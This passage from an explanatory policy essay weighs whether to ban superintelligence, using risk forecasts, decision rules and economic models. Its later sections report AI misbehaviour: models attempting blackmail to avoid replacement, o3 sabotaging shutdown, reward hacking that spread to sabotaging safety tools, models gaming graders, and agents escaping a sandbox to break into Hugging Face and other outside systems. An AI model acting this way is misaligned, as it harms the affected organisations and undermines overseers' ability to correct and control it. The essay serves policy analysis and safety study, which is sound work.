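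Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Forecasters who underestimated AI's benchmark results and revenue did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction too. Benchmarks and revenue measure how capable and useful AI is, which corresponds roughly to Carlsmith's first two premises. Extinction also requires that the systems have dangerous aims, that people fail to contain them and that nobody survives. A forecaster could be badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and still judge those other conditions correctly. More capable AI might even help with alignment or with defence against pathogens.

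People who forecast AI progress accurately aren't necessarily more reliable about extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how much long-term risk they expected. Company leaders did well in Todd's scoring, but they have more influence over next year's products than over whether humanity survives, and inside knowledge of a product schedule doesn't help them predict extinction.

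The record does weaken low estimates that depend on slow progress. A superforecaster who gave a tiny figure in 2022 because superintelligence seemed a century away now has less reason to give it. The expectation that people would notice the danger and respond is still a reason for a low figure, though they would now have less time to respond. The 2026 panel's answers suggest that the correction could be large, since its median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher in the rapid-progress scenario than in the slow one.

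## How much risk is enough to justify a ban

Legislators can't tell whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 8%, but they still have to decide whether to ban superintelligence. They could weigh expected gains against expected losses, guard against the worst outcome, or set a fixed limit on risk, as regulators do for aircraft and reactors. To see how these rules differ, suppose that superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone by 2100 if governments leave it legal, and a 3% chance if they ban it, because somebody might still build it illegally.

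### The break-even calculation

A government that follows expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. A ban passes this test if

Δp × V > B

Here Δp is how much the ban reduces the probability of extinction, and V is the value of what extinction would destroy. B is the benefit people give up because of the ban, after allowing for the chance that superintelligence would have gone wrong.

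Years of life are a convenient unit for comparing a ban's benefits and harms. The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left. The ban in the example lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points, so it gives each person an expected 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 more years, or nearly ten months. It passes if its harms amount to less than that per person.

The formula should use the amount by which a ban would reduce the risk, not the total risk of 5%. Using the total would count danger that the ban leaves in place and give two years per person, which is two and a half times too much. A ban that cut a 50% risk to 49.9% would be worth much less than one that cut a 3% risk to 1%. If a ban raised the risk, for instance by driving the work to less careful developers, no estimate of the total could justify it.

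In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested running such calculations backwards. Dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause gives the probability that would make the spending worthwhile. If a ban set everyone back the equivalent of three months of life, and extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person, the ban would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.25 ÷ 40, or about 0.6 percentage points. Legislators would then only need to judge whether the ban would plausibly reduce the risk by more than that, which is easier than naming an exact figure.

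The answer also depends on whose lives count. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, the people born over the next thousand years would outnumber those alive today by about sixteen to one. Including them makes extinction a far greater loss, but it also makes a permanent ban more harmful, because the ban would deny them the benefits of superintelligence.

### Precaution and extreme losses

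Some dangers may be too poorly understood for this arithmetic. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that governments should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the principle rules out every option, because precautions have dangers of their own. A ban on superintelligence might leave people without a defence against some future pandemic, or require a surveillance system that a dictator could take over. Sunstein proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes, under which governments should try to avoid the worst outcome when nobody can assign probabilities, as long as the precaution isn't too burdensome and doesn't create a comparable danger.

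Maximin is the decision rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It gives no answer in the example, because everyone might die with or without the ban, and the rule does not take into account that this is less likely in one case. Maximin would favour a ban only if the ban ruled out extinction, which nobody can promise.

Sunstein's work on irreversible harm is more useful here. People can repeal a ban but can't undo extinction, so a government that bans first can still change its mind. Investors sometimes pay to postpone a decision for the same reason. The option to change course later is worth most if people will learn a lot while they wait, and least if the ban turns out to be hard to repeal.

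In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when people have little data about a danger, the probability of a loss may fall more slowly than the size of the loss grows. If a loss ten times as large is one-fifth as likely, for example, each tenfold increase in size adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem" because the expected loss depends on whatever cap an analyst puts on the worst loss.

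If only people alive today count, extinction limits how large the loss can be, so the theorem doesn't prove that a ban is justified whatever its drawbacks. It does show why a median forecast can be a poor guide. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer was more than three times the median, so using the median would leave out most of the expected harm.

Counting future generations removes the cap and invites the objection that tiny probabilities of vast losses would justify almost anything. If the future could hold ten million billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it would be as bad as ten million deaths. Governments could then use a far-fetched story to justify banning nearly any new technology, and opponents could tell an equally far-fetched story in which the ban causes extinction. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a tale in which a mugger talks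 Pascal out of his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. The objection defeats any case for a ban that needs such numbers. It doesn't affect the example, where the probabilities are a few in a hundred and the calculation works even if it counts only people alive today.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in other industries often decide in advance how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects many of their limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that stops an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those two limits, regulators typically expect operators to keep reducing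 the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Extinction would kill every member of the public, so it makes sense to compare its risk with the limit for individuals. A 5% chance by 2100 is about 7 in 10,000 a year, seven times the level British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. With the ban in the example, the risk would still be about 4 in 10,000 a year. A limit can therefore show that a risk is too high, but not that a ban would reduce it enough. To meet the British limit, the total risk up to 2100 would have to be below about 0.7%.

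Some regulators are stricter still about accidents that kill many people at once. The Dutch nuclear limit falls a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, so an accident that kills 1,000 people may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year. For the whole human population, the same formula would allow a yearly chance of about one in 70 billion trillion. The Dutch never meant the formula for extinction risk, and nobody could prove that any activity met that limit. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable levels from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, so a legislator who wanted to copy another industry's limit would still have to choose among very different ones.

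The Future of Life Institute models part of its tier proposal on what it believes is the US limit for nuclear meltdowns, one in a million a year. The regulator's published goal is a hundred times looser. In NRC (1997), staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed an objective of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, which is roughly what most people call a meltdown. Across the 94 or so US reactors, that rate would mean about one meltdown a century, compared with about one every ten thousand years at the institute's figure.

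The goal isn't a licensing test either, since NRC guidance is to use safety goals "in a more generic sense and not to make specific licensing decisions". The institute may have been thinking of the one-in-a-million target the regulator suggested in 1986 for large releases of radioactive material. Such releases are rarer than meltdowns because the building around the reactor also has to fail.

The institute has the number wrong, but its broader argument still holds. Spread over the years to 2100, the 5% risk in the example is still about seven times the looser goal, and a meltdown, unlike extinction, might kill nobody. Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison when they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

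The comparison is weaker if superintelligence would bring much greater benefits than a power station. US regulators set their nuclear safety goals partly by comparing reactors with coal plants, which people already accepted. Koessler and colleagues agree that larger benefits can justify a looser limit, and suspect that there may be no existing industry with benefits comparable to AI's.

They also recommend that, for now, risk limits inform decisions without settling them, because estimates are unreliable and a strict limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low ones. They prefer to decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. A legislature could write a ban in the same way. It would use its view of acceptable risk only when choosing which systems to prohibit, so no court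 would have to decide whether a particular model carried a 5% risk.

A risk limit for each system might still let the total risk grow too large. Caputo and colleagues stress that society bears the risk from all companies together. If five companies each built a superintelligence with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the combined risk would be 4.9%.

### What a ban gives up

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs the risk of extinction against the wealth that AI could create. He supposes that advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States historically. In the simplest version of his model, every year of using AI carries the same risk of extinction. By standard estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. A 1% risk is therefore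 equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% growth, so people should use the AI. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, which is more than the growth, so they should stop at once.

As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them and extra money matters less. How fast this happens depends on their risk aversion, which economists write as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. People should then use AI for 40 years at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total risk of one in three. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how much satisfaction wealth can bring. People should then stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

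Another version of the model is closer to the choice about a ban, because the whole risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. The highest risk worth taking is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

When γ is 2, welfare comes to 325 units without AI and 341.7 with it, so the cut-off is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%. Jones repeats the calculation for an AI that also halves the death rate, and for one that makes consumption unlimited overnight:

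| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Cautious people would accept hardly any more extinction risk in exchange for even unlimited wealth, but they would accept much more in exchange for longer lives, because AI would then be saving lives as well as putting them at risk.

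These cut-offs assume that without AI there is no risk from it at all, whereas the ban in the example lowers the risk by only two percentage points, to 3%. If the ban also gives up all the extra growth, that reduction is too small at a γ of 2, where the growth is worth a risk of 4.9%, and just large enough at a γ of 3, where it is worth 1.9%. Whether the ban is justified therefore depends on how steeply people's satisfaction from extra money falls off, which economists have not settled.

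Jones counts future people but discounts their welfare. In the main version, everything more than a century from now gets about 14% of the weight. Giving the future more weight lowers the cut-off for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to 91%, because the benefit of longer lives then accumulates over a very long future. Because the cut-off varies this much, the model is a weak guide for someone who cares about future generations.

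Jones also leaves out the chance to make AI safer by waiting. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, since humanity could recover from the second outcome.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a conclusion much less favourable to a ban. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. In the first model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk of extinction, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

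(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

By this calculation, a permanent ban in the example would save 0.8 years of life per person and give up about 1,290. It would still lose more years than it saved if the chance of superintelligence extending lives that far were only 1 in 1,600. This is Pascal's mugging again, except that the huge, speculative quantity is now a benefit. Anyone who distrusts arguments for a ban that depend on trillions of future people should be just as wary of an argument against a ban that depends on 1,400-year lives.

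In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. That choice matters more than any number in the model, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might come later. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead and finds that position "abhorrent". In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic predicted that people would quote the calculation as support for acceleration. The reply was that looking only at existing people isn't the correct stance overall but may be one part of a more plausible view. Bostrom also writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Legislators still can't simply ignore it, since most governments already care much more about living citizens than about people in the distant future.

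### How a temporary ban changes the sum

A temporary ban only postpones the benefits of superintelligence, and researchers can use the time to reduce the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom therefore also calculates how long it is worth waiting. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, he finds that it is best to launch at once with an initial risk of 5%, after eight months with 20%, and after about nine years with 50%. If research halves the risk every year, even an initial risk of 5% justifies a delay of nearly seven months.

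Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have an AGI to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing before wide deployment, which is almost the reverse of a ban on building it.

These delays are short partly because the basic models assume that 2.5% of people die every year, which gives people 40 more years on average. By Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the real share is about 0.8%, so a short delay would deprive fewer people of a chance at a longer life than the models imply. Roughly, a one-year ban benefits people alive today if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points, rather than 2.5. If the risk starts at 10% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point, which is enough to justify the ban at the real death rate but not at the models' rate.

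Caring about humanity's survival as well as individual lives justifies a much longer wait before launching advanced AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against other dangers that could end humanity in the meantime. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would add as much risk from those dangers as safety research would remove from AI. Suppose the other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and research again removes a tenth of a 5% AI risk every year. The first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of AI risk and adds a tenth of a point from the other dangers. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 16 years, until the AI risk has fallen below 1%, whereas under Bostrom's basic model it is best to launch immediately with the same starting risk and rate of progress. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how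 easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have reason to wait a few more decades. Legislators could guard against this by having the ban expire on a set date unless they renew it. But it would then expire by default even if nobody had made superintelligence safe, which is a reason to tie its end to conditions rather than a date.

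### Who has to prove what

Nobody can currently prove that superintelligence would be safe or that it would be deadly, so whether developers may build it depends on who has the burden of proof. Requiring developers to prove safety would amount to a ban, while requiring the state to prove danger would leave it unable to stop them.

A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while a furniture maker can sell a new chair without asking anyone. Reactor builders are in the same position as drug companies. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes a new US rule that requires applicants to use risk metrics to demonstrate that their designs and procedures provide several layers of defence and an appropriate level of safety. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the regulator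 changed parts of the rule after public comments, some of which called earlier drafts too rigid. The changes left the burden of showing safety with the applicant.

There are good reasons to treat superintelligence the same way. Developers know the most about their systems, stand to profit from them, and would be exposing billions of people who never agreed to the risk. But nobody can strictly prove that something will never happen, so a very demanding standard of proof would amount to a permanent ban. Regulators may also be too cautious, since they get the blame when an approved product kills someone, while nobody can identify the patients who died because a cure came late.

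The law could also split the burden of proof, as courts do in many discrimination cases. The state would first have to show a credible route from a type of system to extinction. If it succeeded, developers would have to prove that their system was safe. The first requirement would keep far-fetched stories from triggering bans, since the state could not meet it for a system such as a spam filter. The state could probably meet it for superintelligence, because many of the people building advanced AI take the danger seriously.

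The developer would have to make a safety case showing that the system's aims are compatible with human survival, or that the system couldn't act on harmful ones. The safety case would also have to show that the evidence from testing still holds once the system has real power, and that nobody could steal or alter the system. Reviewers with no stake in the company would need to be able to reject the safety case.

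Testing alone can't give the necessary confidence. It takes about 30,000 tests without a single failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and nobody can run even one test in which failure means extinction. Aircraft makers face a milder problem, because they can't fly a new design for billions of hours before selling it. Instead they test the parts and build in backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

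That method works only if the failures are independent. If a developer used one copy of an AI model to watch another, both could have the same flaw, or they could cooperate against the developer. Multiplying their failure rates would make the pair look far safer than it was. A convincing safety case would therefore need a theory of why the system behaves as it does. Engineers have that kind of theory for why metal cracks under repeated strain, but nobody has one for today's AI models.

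### Whether the conditions for lifting a ban could be met

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Scher and colleagues quote it, would keep a ban in place until there is scientific agreement about safety and "strong public buy-in". It sets no threshold for either condition and names nobody to judge whether they have been met.

Consensus doesn't require unanimity. Scientists agree that smoking causes cancer and that people are warming the climate, although a few dissent. Scientists reached that agreement by collecting data, but a strict ban would stop people from building the systems that could provide the most relevant data on superintelligence.

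Governments have lifted bans on similar terms before. British law used to forbid clinics from creating pregnancies with mitochondrial donation, a technique that replaces faulty DNA in the part of the cell that produces energy. Researchers could still study it in the laboratory under licence, which let them gather the evidence that made it possible to end the ban. Expert panels reviewed the technique's safety several times, the fertility regulator consulted the public, and in February 2015 MPs voted by 382 to 128 to allow it.

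Public support could be harder to win than scientific agreement. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 88% of American scientists thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. A similar gap over superintelligence could keep a ban in place long after experts had stopped worrying.

A law could make both conditions workable by having an independent panel decide the scientific question and the legislature vote on repeal. Whether the ban ever ended would then depend mostly on how much research it allowed. Researchers permitted to do controlled work on weaker systems might eventually produce a safety case that the panel could accept. A ban that forbade this work too would probably never end, so legislators should weigh it as a permanent ban and count all the benefits it would give up.

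## Whether dangerous systems would give warning first

A government that waits for evidence before banning superintelligence is relying on that evidence to arrive in time. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, weaker systems will misbehave in ways that people can notice and survive, and legislators can respond. A conditional ban could then work, and so could a nearly empty top tier that legislators add to as harms appear. Both approaches fail if a system can behave well until nobody can stop it, because clear evidence of danger would then come too late to act on.

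Supporters of a ban mostly accept that weaker systems will misbehave first. MIRI claims that such failures are weak evidence about a system with a real chance to seize power. Small incidents are hard to interpret because both sides expected them, and an event supports one view over the other only if it was more likely under that view. Suppose a legislator starts out 50% confident that danger will always be visible first and 50% confident that it will one day stay hidden. If the legislator thinks incidents like those of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening under the first view and a 75% chance under the second, seeing them should raise confidence in the first view only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%.

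### What each side expects

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on AI as normal technology, and another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and soon reach superintelligence. That November, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a joint statement in Asterisk with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three of the six had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and had found none.

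They all thought that AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

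Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought strong AGI was as likely as not by 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Their view will look weaker if those years pass without it, but legislators can't wait that long to decide.

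Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it will take feedback from the real world, which would slow development and presumably let outsiders see it coming. *AI 2027* instead expects the fastest progress once AI fully automates AI research, which could happen inside one company. Both sides say that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, and they want governments to watch for it.

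Both sides also agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. This is a significant concession from the sceptics, whose optimism therefore depends on limiting what a misaligned system can do. The *AI 2027* team thinks such limits will help with weaker systems but fail as systems become superhuman. Their longer reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also argues that governments need to prepare for risks that aren't yet immediate.

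### Tests of blackmail and shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and other companies' models control of email at a fictional firm. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios, and that other developers' models behaved similarly. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

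In another version, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test. *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's 2025 write-up, reports that Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. Supporters of a ban can cite this as a small example of what they fear, a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion Claude reached, and whatever led it to judge a scenario real may also have made it more likely to blackmail.

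The nonprofit Palisade Research tested resistance to shutdown more directly the same year. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of simple maths problems and warned it partway through that the computer was about to shut down. o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told the model plainly that shutdown took priority over the problems, and it stopped resisting. Palisade later found other models that sometimes interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions.

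Sceptics can reasonably conclude that o3 had conflicting instructions and no wish to survive. MIRI's argument about shutdown does not depend on such a wish, so the experiment is consistent with both views.

Anthropic has since traced the blackmail to online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A sceptic would see this as ordinary engineering, in which people find a fault, explain it and fix it. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, cautions that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to game the benchmarks, since either would produce the same scores.

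Fixing blackmail also did not end other misconduct. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.

Another experiment suggests more directly how a warning could disappear. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an experimental model that it had given information about ways to cheat and then trained on real coding tasks. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, none of which anyone had trained it to do (IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* gives a summary). Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so tests limited to conversation would have missed the problem.

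The same study also offers sceptics some support. The researchers caught the behaviour and largely prevented it from spreading by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, so it no longer learned to associate cheating with being malicious. So far, though, this remedy addresses a problem that the researchers already knew to look for.

### Models that aim at the grader

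Much of today's AI training is reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart by watching them as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

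The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this problem by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise they had made. A model that cared about its developers' wishes would follow the leadership's preference in both cases, while a reward-seeker would do what the grader rewarded.

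Højmark and colleagues tried this on versions of o3 saved early and late in a single training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. With about 300 samples for each condition, the copies broke their promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
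| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at close to this 87% rate before the researchers changed its beliefs. It looked honest only when it believed that honesty would score well. The early version is harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made it much more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect by itself.

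A second experiment used trivial coding style choices, so that morality played no part. Across 14 evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the invented documents set two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other. The researchers also tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The documents shifted behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average in the ordinary version, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

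Supporters of a ban can cite much of this evidence. More training made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted, and Højmark and colleagues expect the trend to continue as companies scale up reinforcement learning. A reward-seeking model has no reason to behave well once nobody is grading it. It might also treat safety tests as another task to score well on. When the researchers described a conflict between grader and user in a prompt, some models, including GPT-5.5, took it for a test and picked the answer they thought the testers wanted.

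Sceptics can reply that the researchers did detect the reward-seeking, and in versions of o3 that had no safety training and that OpenAI never released. A model can also seek reward without wanting power. One model might value a high score for its own sake, while another might seek approval only to protect some other aim until it can act on it. Only the second fits the concern about a system that waits for its chance, and the method can't distinguish the two.

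Even so, this result separates the two views better than the blackmail tests do. It confirms one premise of the argument for a hidden danger, that training can produce good behaviour that depends on a belief about who is judging it. It also shows that outsiders could measure this dependence if they were allowed to retrain copies of a model. A regulator who could only ask the model questions would probably miss it.

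### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running routine tests of an internal research model's hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, writes that the agents were trying to find the answers to the test. Hundreds of agents took part and coordinated on a secret message board.

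Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed on 16 July that part of its production infrastructure had been affected. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI's investigators also found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, because agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

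OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July, and they wrote a 91-page report (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). This made the incident one of the better documented in AI, but the study's date range excluded most of the earlier warning signs.

In a sceptical response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) treat the break-in mainly as a security failure that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented. They also take the year's incidents as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. The public also reacted fiercely even though the harm was relatively small.

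They contrast this with the prevailing view among AI safety researchers, who see the incidents largely as a failure of alignment. These researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, and later incidents to be more common and more damaging. A supporter of a ban could add that nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company, and that the early signs didn't prevent the attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model, before customers use it. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as hacking. These concessions matter for a ban because the sceptics' case for waiting relied partly on customers trying systems on small tasks first.

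The incident supports the continuity hypothesis less than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. People can observe only the agents they catch, and those agents would be expected to have hidden their actions badly. But the incident also doesn't show an AI pretending to be safe while it waited for power. The agents recklessly pursued a good test result, much as both theories would predict of systems at this level of capability.

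Whether anyone lost control depends on what control means. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write about loss of control at length rarely establish what control is or what is being lost. The agents did things that OpenAI didn't intend, so the break-in was a loss of control in the broad sense, but not in the narrower sense that people can no longer correct or shut down a system. If loss of control were a legal trigger, the law's drafters would have to choose between those meanings, and their choice would determine whether the warning had already come.

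### Claude's actions on real systems

Anthropic's models have also acted against real organisations, and the company's search for such cases shows how easily people can miss a warning. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases it had found by scanning about 141,000 test records. It later reviewed records the scan had missed and found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

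Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. It also describes a much wider search of about 481 million records, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. This partly answers the worry that people know only about the agents they catch, although a Claude model did much of the reviewing and might share blind spots with the models it was checking.

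In each case the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Investigators identified two recurring problems. Claude was reckless, meaning it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and its reasoning was biased, because it tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet (Anthropic).

The second problem is that Claude behaved badly in reality at least partly because it thought it was being tested. This is almost the opposite of what supporters of a ban fear most, which is a model that behaves well in tests and badly in reality. It counts slightly against the idea that these models were hiding their aims. It also means that a model's beliefs about testing can make it look either more or less dangerous than it is.

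Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it later retreated from the letter. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes the letter's explanation harder to accept. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The usual safeguards against hacking were off in all these tests, so the results don't show how often a customer's copy would do the same.

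Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, disclosed milder cases, some from the company's own staff using Claude. Claude had run commands on a server it shouldn't have touched, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The company called the real-world impact minimal and considered the cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

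A sceptic would see the October cases as a sign that oversight is working, since the company found minor faults and published them. A supporter of a ban would stress that the model kept going when it met a restriction, as MIRI's argument predicts a system good at finishing tasks will do. The cases provide almost no evidence for one view over the other, because both predict many small, clumsy violations from today's agents.

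The response to the year's incidents is more informative, since a warning helps only if people act on it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies paused or slowed some training and releases, but neither stopped entirely. Anthropic moved some teams to security work until they met set criteria. It also built software that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test and alerts a person (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). The British and American bills to ban superintelligence followed within weeks, but neither has become law. The incidents changed company practice and started a legislative debate, but a conditional ban would need a faster and firmer response.

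### Why Anthropic's models posed little risk

Assessments of misalignment risk have become less reassuring over the past year. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged the risk of AI actions that contribute to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In early 2026, METR (2026) accepted a similar rating for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because people had used it for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had already broken into an outside system during a test in January, but nobody knew this when METR made its assessment. METR's statement was accurate because the break-in didn't happen in public use, but the clean record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

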